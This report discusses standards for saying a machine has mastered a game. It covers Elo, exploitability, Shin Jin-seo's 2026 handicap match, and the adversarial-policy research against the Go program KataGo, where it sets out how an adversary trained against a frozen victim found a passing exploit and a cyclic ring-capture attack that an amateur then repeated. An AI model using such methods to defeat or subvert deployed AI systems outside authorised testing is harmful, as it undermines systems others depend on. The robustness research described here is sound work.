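# When has a machine won a game? Superhuman play and the test of whether people can still exploit it

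## What it can mean to say that a machine has won a game

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long used games to measure progress, and laboratories and newspapers have announced that machines "beat", "mastered" or "solved" checkers, chess, Go, poker and several video games. These words can refer to different achievements. The machine may have won a single match against a champion. It may win nearly all its games against anyone who plays in the normal way. It may have no weakness that a person could learn to exploit. Or mathematicians may have proved how the game must end if neither side makes a mistake. Few people had reason to distinguish between these until early 2023, when strong Go programs turned out to have a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

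In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post by a user named Taran on the discussion site LessWrong, says everyone agreed afterwards that "the era of human Go dominance was over". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), from the non-profit research organisation FAR AI, quotes Lee as calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated".

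The programs then got much stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In their conference talk on the paper, they estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, would win about 99.97% of its games against AlphaGo, and that KataGo would win about 98% against AlphaZero. Yet Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the research team, beat a version of KataGo in 14 games out of 15. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, it was the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, and he played without computer help. He had studied a trick that another program had found.

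Whether machines had won Go by then depends on what winning means.

### Four standards

From the least demanding to the most, the candidates are these:

- Winning a match: a machine beats a champion over an agreed number of games under agreed conditions.
- Being superhuman on average: a machine beats the best human players in ordinary play, as match results or ratings show.
- Having no human-simple exploit. An exploit is a strategy that wins reliably against one system by using a specific error of that system, without being strong play in general. It is human-simple if a person can learn it in reasonable time and carry it out unaided during play, whoever or whatever discovered it. By the no-exploit standard, a game is over only when some system exists against which no human-simple exploit works.
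- Being solved: someone has proved the outcome of the game under perfect play, usually along with a strategy that secures it.

The no-exploit standard combines ideas suggested by remarks in the Go debate, but none of the people discussed below stated it in this form.

A match win is the easiest claim to establish, since the score is the evidence, but it supports the fewest conclusions. If two players were exactly equal, a given one of them would still win at least four games out of five in 6 cases out of 32, or about 19% of the time, so a 4–1 result is by itself weak evidence of who is better in the long run. The result also depends on what the human player knows about the program. A champion who has had months to look for its mistakes is better prepared than one who has never seen it play. In their talk, Wang and colleagues remarked that Lee Sedol's 2016 match might have gone very differently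 had he known of the weakness that Pelrine used, though this is conjecture.

Showing that a machine is better on average requires many games against many strong opponents, or a rating that stands in for them, while showing that it has solved the game requires a proof. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) defines solving a game as finding an optimal strategy, one that guarantees the best possible outcome however the opponent plays. Game theorists also recognize weaker and stronger results. The weakest establishes only who wins and may leave the winning moves unknown, in which case no machine can play them. A stronger result gives a strategy from the starting position, and the strongest gives the best move in every legal position.

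One person with a working exploit is enough to show that a program fails the no-exploit standard. Showing that a program passes is much harder, because the search for exploits has no natural end. Ten years without a successful one may mean that none exists, or that nobody has looked in the right way. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, with professionals among its users, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before they found it. The definition requires only that some program meet the standard, so a game can be won even if other programs are exploitable. Someone who wants to say that a game is still open therefore has to consider every leading program, and any that might replace them.

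A program can meet the strictest standard without beating anybody. Noughts and crosses is a solved game, and a perfect program will never lose it, but neither will a careful adult. In games where good play leads to a draw, a program that cannot lose to a person may still fail to beat the best people, so anyone who claims that a machine has won should say which of the two they mean.

### Average strength and the Elo rating

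The usual measure of average strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers yields an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equal ratings give ½. A lead of 400 points gives ten to one, or about 0.91.

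For example, Wang and colleagues rate KataGo at about 4500 when it examines 512 positions (called visits) before each move, and the top human player at the time at 3845. More visits mean stronger play. The exponent is (3845 − 4500)/400, or about −1.64, and 10 to that power is about 0.023. The expected score is 1/1.023, or 0.977. KataGo should therefore win about 98 games in 100 against that player, using only a small fraction of the search it can do on good hardware.

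KataGo's rating of 4500 was estimated from games between programs, not games against people. The researchers started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the strongest living player, rated it accordingly, and then used games between programs to place KataGo on the same scale. They noted that 20 wins out of 20 do not quite justify this assumption, since the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is a win rate of 83%. Using that lower figure, and treating the four professionals as equal to the top player, would reduce the programs' ratings by about 120 points. KataGo's expected score against the top player would still be around 95%, so the case that it was superhuman on average does not depend on the exact rating given to ELF OpenGo.

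Elo's formula assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is stronger than C by the sum of the two gaps. Wang and colleagues state this assumption when they calculate their ratings, and the rest of their paper shows a case where it fails. They built an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular system, called the victim. Their adversary learned to beat KataGo, and it also won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo, which it had not been trained to play. In a comment under Taran's post, a member of the team pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245 and be among the best 250 players in the world. Yet the commenter, by his own description a weak amateur, could beat the adversary, so no single rating can describe its strength.

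Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on Elo where cycles are likely. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested search algorithms on more than 400 games and simulated environments. They ranked the algorithms with AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization, two methods that do not assume transitivity. These methods rank the participating programs more fairly, but they cannot account for an opponent who was absent from the tournament, such as one using an exploit that nobody has discovered yet.

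### Exploitability

Game theory has a quantity that covers absent opponents. Write π for the program's fixed way of playing and σ for any strategy an opponent might use. Let u(σ, π) be the opponent's average payoff when σ meets π, and let v be the value of the game, which is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v.

The measure is how much more the program's most successful possible opponent gets than v, the amount that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. It is never below zero, because a perfect player always gets at least v. If it is zero, nobody can do better against the program than against perfect play.

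In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. A program that always plays rock has exploitability 1, since an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. If the program instead plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best reply is still paper, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the exploitability is 0.1. A program that picks each of the three equally often has exploitability 0. But it also averages a score of 0 against every opponent, however weak, so being hard to exploit is different from being good at beating people.

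Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible states at roughly 10^172 and say that any practical Go program must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach. But one can find an opponent σ that does well. The best possible opponent must score at least as much, so every successful adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and colours are drawn by lot, the value of the game is ½. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting the researchers judged to be well above the best humans. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

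This still differs from the no-exploit standard because the maximum is taken over every possible strategy, including ones that no person could memorise or calculate at the board. The adversary examined hundreds of positions before each move. A program might be easy for such opponents to exploit even if no person could do so.

To get at the stricter view of winning, restrict the maximum. Let H be the set of strategies that a person can learn in reasonable time and carry out unaided. Then

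human-simple exploitability of π = max over σ in H of u(σ, π) − v.

This report uses the restricted formula to make the claim precise, but the literature on Go does not use it. Human-simple exploitability can never exceed full exploitability, because every strategy in H is also in the full set. Unlike full exploitability, it can be negative, which happens when even the best strategy a person can use gets less than perfect play would. By the no-exploit standard, a game is over when some program has a human-simple exploitability of zero or less.

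Put this way, the standard is far more lenient than a demand for perfect play. A Go program can make many errors and still meet it, so long as no person can build a winning plan from them. The standard is also vaguer, because "reasonable time" isn't precisely defined. A trick that an average club player learns in an afternoon clearly belongs in H, but a plan that takes a grandmaster five years to prepare is harder to classify. Pelrine's case falls fairly clearly within H. Taran took him to be a sixth-dan amateur, about the level of an international master in chess, well below a professional but far above a casual player. His 14 wins in 15 games suggest a human-simple exploitability of around 0.43 for the program he played, though so few games give only a rough estimate.

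### How an average can hide a losing opponent

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A club has 200 members, and a program plays each of them 20 times. Against 199 of them, it wins 3,960 of 3,980 games. The remaining member is one of the club's weaker players, but he has learned a trick and wins 19 of his 20 games. The program finishes with 3,961 wins in 4,000 games, or 99%.

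That score corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points over the field. The formula predicts that, against such a lead, a below-average member of the field will win fewer than one game in a hundred, but this one wins 95. He accounts for nearly half of the program's 39 defeats. Sorting the defeats by opponent would make this obvious, but the total alone doesn't show it.

Suppose he now teaches the trick to everyone else. The program's score drops from 99% to about 5% and its rating falls sharply, although its code has not changed. Its human-simple exploitability is still 0.45 or more (again counting a win as 1 and drawing lots for colours), as it has been since the program was finished, before anyone knew the trick. Exploitability does not change because it already includes what opponents could learn. The rating depends on what they currently know, so a machine can be superhuman on average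 one year and not the next without getting any worse.

The club also contains a cycle, in which the program beats the ordinary members, they beat the man with the trick, and he beats the program. Game theorists call this non-transitivity, and it also occurs in Go. KataGo beats top professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, beat the adversary by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to FAR AI. The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary, which chose its moves as if it were playing a weak version of KataGo, but the researchers doubted that a better model of its opponent would have helped it win.

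### The dispute over the word "solved"

People began arguing about what to call the result almost as soon as it became known. Taran's LessWrong post of 19 February 2023 originally had a title announcing that Go had been "un-solved". The first complaint, from a commenter, was that "solved" does not mean superhuman ability.

Taran conceded the point as far as game theory went, but replied that people in AI often say chess is solved when they mean that the problem of building a superhuman chess program is solved. Taran thought people should stop calling Go solved in this looser sense and talk about it more as they talked about StarCraft, a strategy video game. Others still objected. One called the usage terrible because the term already had a technical meaning, and another proposed asking anyone who says chess is solved whether it is a draw or a win for White. Taran replied that the two senses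 rarely conflict, because the games that theorists solve are so much simpler than the ones AI researchers have in mind. The readers' votes went against Taran, who then changed the title.

The technical objection was correct. If "solved" means proved, Go was never solved and Pelrine could not have unsolved it. The old title turned a discovery about some programs into a claim about the game. But the objectors did not supply the word Taran needed. Before renaming the post, Taran had asked for an adjective or short phrase for the quality that chess has and StarCraft lacks with respect to AI. "Superhuman" does not fit, because KataGo was superhuman by every rating and still lacked this quality, and neither does "solved", because chess has not been solved. The quality looks very much like the absence of an exploit simple enough for a person to use.

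A second objection in the same thread was about who had won. A program had discovered the trick, after training that used as much as 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and one commenter thought it misleading to say that strong humans had beaten the machine. Taran replied that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and then plays it over the board has beaten Carlsen, and nobody credits the computer. The definition of a human-simple exploit supports Taran's view, because it depends only on whether a person can carry out the exploit alone, not on where the idea came from.

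The new title's "no superhuman Go AIs" shifted the problem to the word "superhuman", since KataGo plainly was superhuman by its ratings. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that he had wrestled with the question and that his group now said "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, said in the same article that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording is the clearest of these and closely matches the two measures, since Elo measures average play and exploitability measures the worst case. It leaves open whether the worst case that counts is one that only another machine could bring about or one that a person can produce alone at the board.

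## Go in ordinary play, from AlphaGo in 2016 to the handicap match of 2026

Go's reputation as a game lost to machines rests on three results from 2016 and 2017, all in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, began each game against KataGo with a large lead and won the match by two games to one. Some headlines made this sound like a reversal. It is hard to understand how large his lead was, and what he did with it, without knowing a few of the rules.

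### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point where two lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move afterwards. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

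A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but the usual rules forbid placing a stone in either one because it would have no liberties. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, join a living group or capture the stones around it. Its owner normally leaves it on the board, and the opponent removes it when the game ends. A large group can be worth dozens of points, so misjudging whether it is alive can lose a game that was otherwise won.

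At the end of the game, the players compare territory, the empty points each has surrounded, and adjust for stones or prisoners depending on the rule set. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi. In *go lives*, the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the 2026 match, and Morse put fair komi at about 7.5 points.

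In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones. With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move, as if White had passed after Black's first move. In Shin's match, White also received only half a point of komi. Morse values this handicap at about one and a half free moves, or 18 to 18.5 points.

### How Go was lost

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. People still remember the fourth game, which Lee won after playing move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report on the start of Shin's match in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, AlphaGo's calculations had not covered the move. The program then made a series of elementary mistakes and resigned.

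Lee's move 78 exploited an error by AlphaGo, but it was not a strategy that anyone could reuse to beat the program reliably. It worked in one position, which Lee had reached by playing very well, and he lost the next game.

Around the new year of 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, won 60 games without a loss. That is much better statistical evidence than a five-game match. If its opponents had had a 5% chance of winning each game, the probability of their losing all 60 would have been less than 5%. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

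Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, but not on the strength of the Ke Jie match alone. She points out that three wins don't show that AlphaGo was better overall. In October 2017, however, DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, she argues, the October version would have won more than half. (The October version was also the one that learned only from self-play. 羊城晚报 wrongly attributes that method to the program Ke faced.)

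Grace's step from 11% to one half relies on Elo's assumption that strength is transitive. The assumption probably causes little error here, since all three players were playing ordinary Go. The threshold is so low that even a sizeable error in it would hardly matter. By 2017, then, machines had won matches and were superhuman on average. Those results did not establish whether the machines had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo for outsiders to examine.

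### The terms of the 2026 match

By 2026 professionals had been playing informal games against programs for years, usually with a handicap. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, a Chinese program that professionals can challenge online, wins roughly 90% of its games at a minute per move when it gives them two stones. Shin trained with AI for more than ten hours a day, and said he had never beaten it in practice with two stones, though he had a chance with three.

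The organisers nevertheless set the handicap at two. The games took place in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July. 羊城晚报 reported these conditions:

- Shin had five hours for each game, and after that 30 seconds for each move.
- KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.
- KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.
- Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

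The newspaper did not report which network (set of trained weights) KataGo used. This matters because KataGo's networks differ in strength and in how well they withstand known exploits.

KataGo's settings also mattered. It has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by matching a copy that searched deeply against a copy that searched less. The stronger copy learned to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. According to Morse, the organisers had turned some of these features down. In ordinary mode, KataGo plays moves that would be good against a player like itself, which is not the best way to recover an 18-point deficit against a human.

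이 (2026) reported in *'세계 최강' 신진서, 두 점 깔고도 넘지 못한 벽…AI 바둑 카타고에 불계패* that AI analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the first game. That estimate assumes both sides will play about as well as the engine from then on, so it doesn't predict how a human player will do. This is why it can differ so much from what FineArt's record would suggest.

### Three games

Shin lost the first game after 245 moves. On the third move, KataGo made an unusual approach to a corner, which Shin said afterwards had wiped out all his preparation. He had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middle of the game and then hold on, but he defended too cautiously and the lead shrank. At move 90 he made a small mistake, which KataGo exploited at once, and he then had to try to kill a white group in the centre. The attack failed, he lost a large group in the lower left, and he resigned.

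In the second game, Shin tried to leave KataGo less room by playing the "flying knife", one of the longest standard corner sequences in Go. This settled a large part of the board while he kept his lead. Top players study these sequences in advance, so Shin could play from memory instead of calculating. KataGo's search has no information about what its opponent has memorised. According to Morse, the program rated the corner as a complicated fight that would be hard for Black, but Shin already knew the answers.

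KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin thought for a time that he was losing. He survived the fight, played an accurate endgame and won by 4.5 points. The game lasted 299 moves according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), but 290 according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026).

The third game was calmer. Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and hold solid territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the Korean news agency Yonhap. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board into the centre, which he converted into points. He won by 11.5 after 221 moves.

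### Why avoiding fights worked

Shin could win without outplaying KataGo, as long as he lost fewer than 18 points to it over the whole game. He could expect to lose some points in each unsettled area, so he benefited from settling such areas early, even if he gave up a little to do so.

Suppose a player leads by 15 points and would lose 6 on average if the two sides fought over an open corner. Closing the corner quietly for a loss of 2 is then the better choice, although an engine will mark it as a 2-point mistake. By Morse's account, Shin did much the same in the third game. His lead shrank by 7 points, and he gave up a good part of them deliberately to make the rest of the game simpler.

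Fights were especially dangerous for Shin because they require more judgements than simple positions do about which line of play is worth more. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but the program was better at judging the resulting positions. A person may see two lines clearly and still not know which is better. 羊城晚报 adds that fights are also hard psychologically, because when a strong program starts one or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent has to assume it has a good continuation ready.

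Lantz suggested to Morse that Shin was using his knowledge of how KataGo selects moves. To some extent he was, since the flying knife worked so well partly because the program could not allow for his memory. But a strategy prepared for a particular opponent is not an exploit if it is also strong play in general, and Shin's was. Simplifying when ahead is good play against any stronger opponent, and players taking a handicap have always done it. The flying knife normally gives both sides a fair result, so it preserved Shin's lead without relying on a blunder by KataGo. The plan also depended on Shin's strength, since an amateur who copied the opening would still lose the rest of the game.

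Morse said firmly that the known exploit, which Kellin Pelrine had used in 2023, played no part in Shin's wins. The conditions published in 羊城晚报 include no rule against it, and Morse spoke as if Shin had been free to try it, though Morse thought that "would have been lame". There may have been an informal agreement not to use it, but neither account mentions one.

Morse also believes that the exploit would have failed, because KataGo's developers have since trained the program on the positions it used to misjudge. However, the project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this training began in December 2022, and that a variant of the same attack still beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. Shin did not try the exploit in the 2026 match, so the match does not show whether it works against later networks.

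### The match in the headlines

Several headlines omitted the handicap. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) announced a "human victory" over the AI god of Go. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, in the Hong Kong paper 信報, mentioned the comeback and the prize money, but the two-stone handicap appeared only in the article. By contrast, the headline in 观察者网 opened with the two stones, and the article noted that the match was not on equal terms.

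In English, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* appeared on 5 September, more than six weeks after the last game. It names Shin, KataGo and 21 July, so it is about the same match. The "3-hour match" in its full headline cannot mean the whole series, because the second game alone took about 4 hours 50 minutes.

The article's opening wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July. He had already won a game two days earlier and, more importantly, Pelrine had beaten KataGo without a handicap in 2023. FAR AI lists a win by Pelrine against a version that used 100,000 visits per move. After the second game, 천 claimed more narrowly that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap. That description is fair to Shin, because Pelrine's games were not official and Shin won by playing good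 Go.

### What a handicap measures

A handicap can measure how much stronger one player is than another. If two players win about equally often when the weaker one gets a two-stone handicap, the gap between them is two stones. Chess players use odds in a similar way, with the stronger side giving up a piece. When a program wins every even game, the results can't show whether people are catching up, but a change in the handicap they need can.

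Three games measure the gap only roughly. If Shin's true chance of winning each game had been 10%, like that of FineArt's opponents, he would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. His true chance was therefore probably higher, but his results are compatible with anything from about 10% to near certainty.

The gap also varies with the player and the time limit. In *Code Name*, forum user xela (2026) tallied fast games from April 2026 in which professionals had five minutes each plus three periods of 30 seconds. They lost the only game at three stones, on time, and won the only one at four. At five stones they won one game out of three, and at six they won both. But three months later, another professional, with five hours to think, won a series at two stones.

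Shin's margins don't reliably show how he would have done in even games, because he would have had no lead that let him simplify and would have had to take on the fights that he avoided. He gave up about 14 points of his opening lead in the second game and 7 in the third, and similar losses from an even start would have meant defeats by roughly those amounts. Morse noted that a 7-point loss might even make a close game if Shin played Black without komi, but he did not really believe it.

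The sponsors plan to hold the match every year and adjust KataGo's settings or the handicap. Over time, the matches could give a good record of the average gap, but they would not show whether KataGo has a human-simple exploit. With two extra stones, Black almost certainly wins under perfect play, so no result can exceed the game's value for Black. Shin could have won all three games without showing that KataGo is exploitable.

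A program can be close to perfect play on average and still be exploitable. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfection, and that a perfect player would probably gain even less than that. His estimate assumes that the perfect player doesn't know in advance where KataGo goes wrong. Pelrine was very far from perfect, but he knew where KataGo goes wrong, and he won his games without a handicap.

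## How an amateur learned to beat KataGo

Kellin Pelrine knew where KataGo goes wrong because he had studied the games of a program built solely to beat it. Wang and colleagues trained that program without knowing what it would find. A team member later recalled that about half the people who commented on the plan thought such a weakness was very unlikely to turn up, while the rest thought weaknesses so obviously existed that there was no point in demonstrating one.

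### Training a program against one opponent

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then builds a tree of continuations, adding one position per visit. From a position x with KataGo to move, it goes to whichever next position c has the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

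Here V(c) is the average winning estimate over the positions already examined from c onwards, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, and S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards. The constant α balances the two terms. The search therefore keeps returning to moves that have turned out well, but it also tries barely examined moves that the network rates as likely. At the opponent's turns, it instead follows the moves that are worst for KataGo.

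KataGo learned by self-play, in games against copies of itself. Training adjusts its network to predict the results of these games and the moves that the search selects. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The search uses the same network to predict moves for both sides, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy.

Wang and colleagues kept most of this method but replaced the copy with a frozen KataGo, which stayed the same while the adversary learned. They trained the adversary only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They also changed the adversary's search to draw KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network, so the adversary plans against the replies KataGo is likely to make, even bad ones.

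This faster version treats KataGo as if it played without searching. A more exact version runs a complete KataGo search at every KataGo turn the adversary simulates, which multiplies the computation. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits of its own would need about 2.5 million visits per move. The researchers therefore used the faster version for their main results.

The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights, the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers could have let the adversary use them too.

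They also started the adversary from random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger ordinary player. A random player loses every game to a strong one and would normally learn little from the results. But the adversary, like KataGo, also learned to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games (later, more than three quarters), it moved on to a stronger network or one that searched more. In the main run, the last opponent examined 131,072 positions per move.

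That run took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics card for data centres, or roughly three weeks on a hundred of them. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used at most 14% as much computing. It played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but its games took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so deeply in the later ones. A version from about halfway through the run, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

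The amount of training matters to the argument because anybody could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. The researchers wanted a program that could beat KataGo while remaining bad at Go.

### An attack that depended on the scoring rule

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs playing each other need an automatic rule, so the researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, the rules used in the largest share of KataGo's training games. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, and the only stones removed are those that could not survive even if their opponent never defended.

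The adversary took one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones there. Any human would call those stones dead, but they stayed on the board and made the empty points around them neutral. The adversary then passed, KataGo passed too, and the adversary's corner was worth more than all the points that counted for KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move in these games, its average estimate was a win by about 135 points, although one more pass would make it lose by 86.

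Training this adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Some Go players objected that the trick had nothing to do with Go as people play it. FAR AI replied that nothing built into KataGo tells it how humans play, and that it was largely luck that the trick didn't work under human rules. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, so it lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use.

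That answers the objection that the test was unfair, but the attack is still poor evidence about whether people can beat KataGo. The attack fails when KataGo uses even 32 visits per move, and under ordinary human rules the players would have counted the stray stones as dead.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until its own secure territory was the only place left to play. The adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They went back to looking for weaknesses, this time in the patched KataGo, but for a long time the new adversary made no headway against versions that used search. The team member recalled that they considered cancelling the run but left it going because they had idle graphics cards. A few days later, the adversary's win rate began to climb.

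### The cyclic attack

Games from different stages of training show how the new attack developed. At first the adversary exploited small misjudgements by early versions of KataGo, with no pattern that a human analyst could find. Later it learned to surround a large group that was nearly out of liberties, among many stones that KataGo could capture immediately. This worked only when KataGo did not search. About halfway through training, the adversary began leading KataGo to form its stones into a ring and then capturing the ring. It needed almost all of the remaining training to make this work when KataGo searched deeply.

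Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always with 600 visits of its own, against KataGo at different levels of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing patch and the last two for KataGo without it. Fifty games leave a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way, but the decline from top to bottom is clear, though slow. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. At 4,096 visits it is already well beyond any human, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

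More search helps because it lets KataGo find the capture before it becomes unavoidable. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary had trained against deep search and learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games at low search. KataGo also chose a losing move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, even when given a billion visits per position.

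### The trap on the board

One game the researchers analysed in detail shows how the attack usually goes. KataGo played Black and examined 1,600 positions per move. The adversary began so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human player would have agreed.

At move 20, White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. An inner group like this may be alive on its own, but by normal judgement this one was dead because Black could surround it. Elsewhere, White stayed near the edges and left the centre to Black. The researchers suspect this made the next stage easier, because KataGo often doesn't respond to moves in areas where it is already strong.

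Black's stones surrounded the square and joined into a ring. From move 74, White slowly built a second wall around the outside. This took more than a hundred moves, and Black could have broken out or made the ring safe at many points.

White had now surrounded the ring of Black stones that enclosed its inner group. If White could fill the ring's last liberties first, it would capture the ring and save the supposedly dead stones inside. A beginner with a few months' experience might have found the move that would have saved the ring. At move 189, White removed Black's last chance to save it, and the game continued for another 109 moves with Black hopelessly behind.

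In most of the games it loses this way, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for almost the whole game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less confident.

The researchers examined ten of the games the adversary lost. In every one, it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it. In some cases this was because it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and so did not treat the capture as urgent.

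### Playing it by hand

Pelrine learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games before he played, and according to FAR AI he had no other help from a computer. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* says he won "by using suggestions from another computer program", but this wording could suggest that the program advised him during the games.

He followed a plan rather than a memorised sequence, because KataGo's moves differ from game to game. He had to build the inner group, let the program surround it, surround the program's ring, and make the capture certain before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. He lost one of 15 games on the Go server KGS. In that game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

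Pelrine also beat KataGo when it was searching 100,000 visits per move. This version used a network that KataGo's developer had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat. Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that completing the ring was the best move for KataGo, which was playing Black. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

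He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. He then gave the KGS program three, five and nine extra stones at the start and beat it each time. Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to win his 2026 match against KataGo. With nine extra stones, a top professional would be practically certain to beat any human or program.

Other people soon repeated the trick, and FAR AI links to human wins against two other programs, the Chinese program FineArt and Sai. An experienced player who watched many of these games noticed that the adversary relied on how the particular network it had trained against tended to play. It often blundered even after reaching a winning position, because that network was unlikely to punish the mistake. Human players formed the ring less reliably, but once they were winning they usually closed off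 every escape. People seem to have learned the idea in a more general form than the program that discovered it.

The same adversary plays normal Go very badly. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat it twice, and he beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. Wang and colleagues also put the ring-capturing adversary on KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games against the public, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

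### Why the network misjudges a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but fails for large rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate surroundings. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers, which Wu compared to a game of telephone.

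A natural way to count liberties in such a network is to pass running totals along the stones of a group. Suppose five stones stand in a row with one liberty each. The middle stone receives a total of two from each side, adds its own liberty, and gets the correct count, five. The method also works if the group branches, because each liberty has only one path to any given stone.

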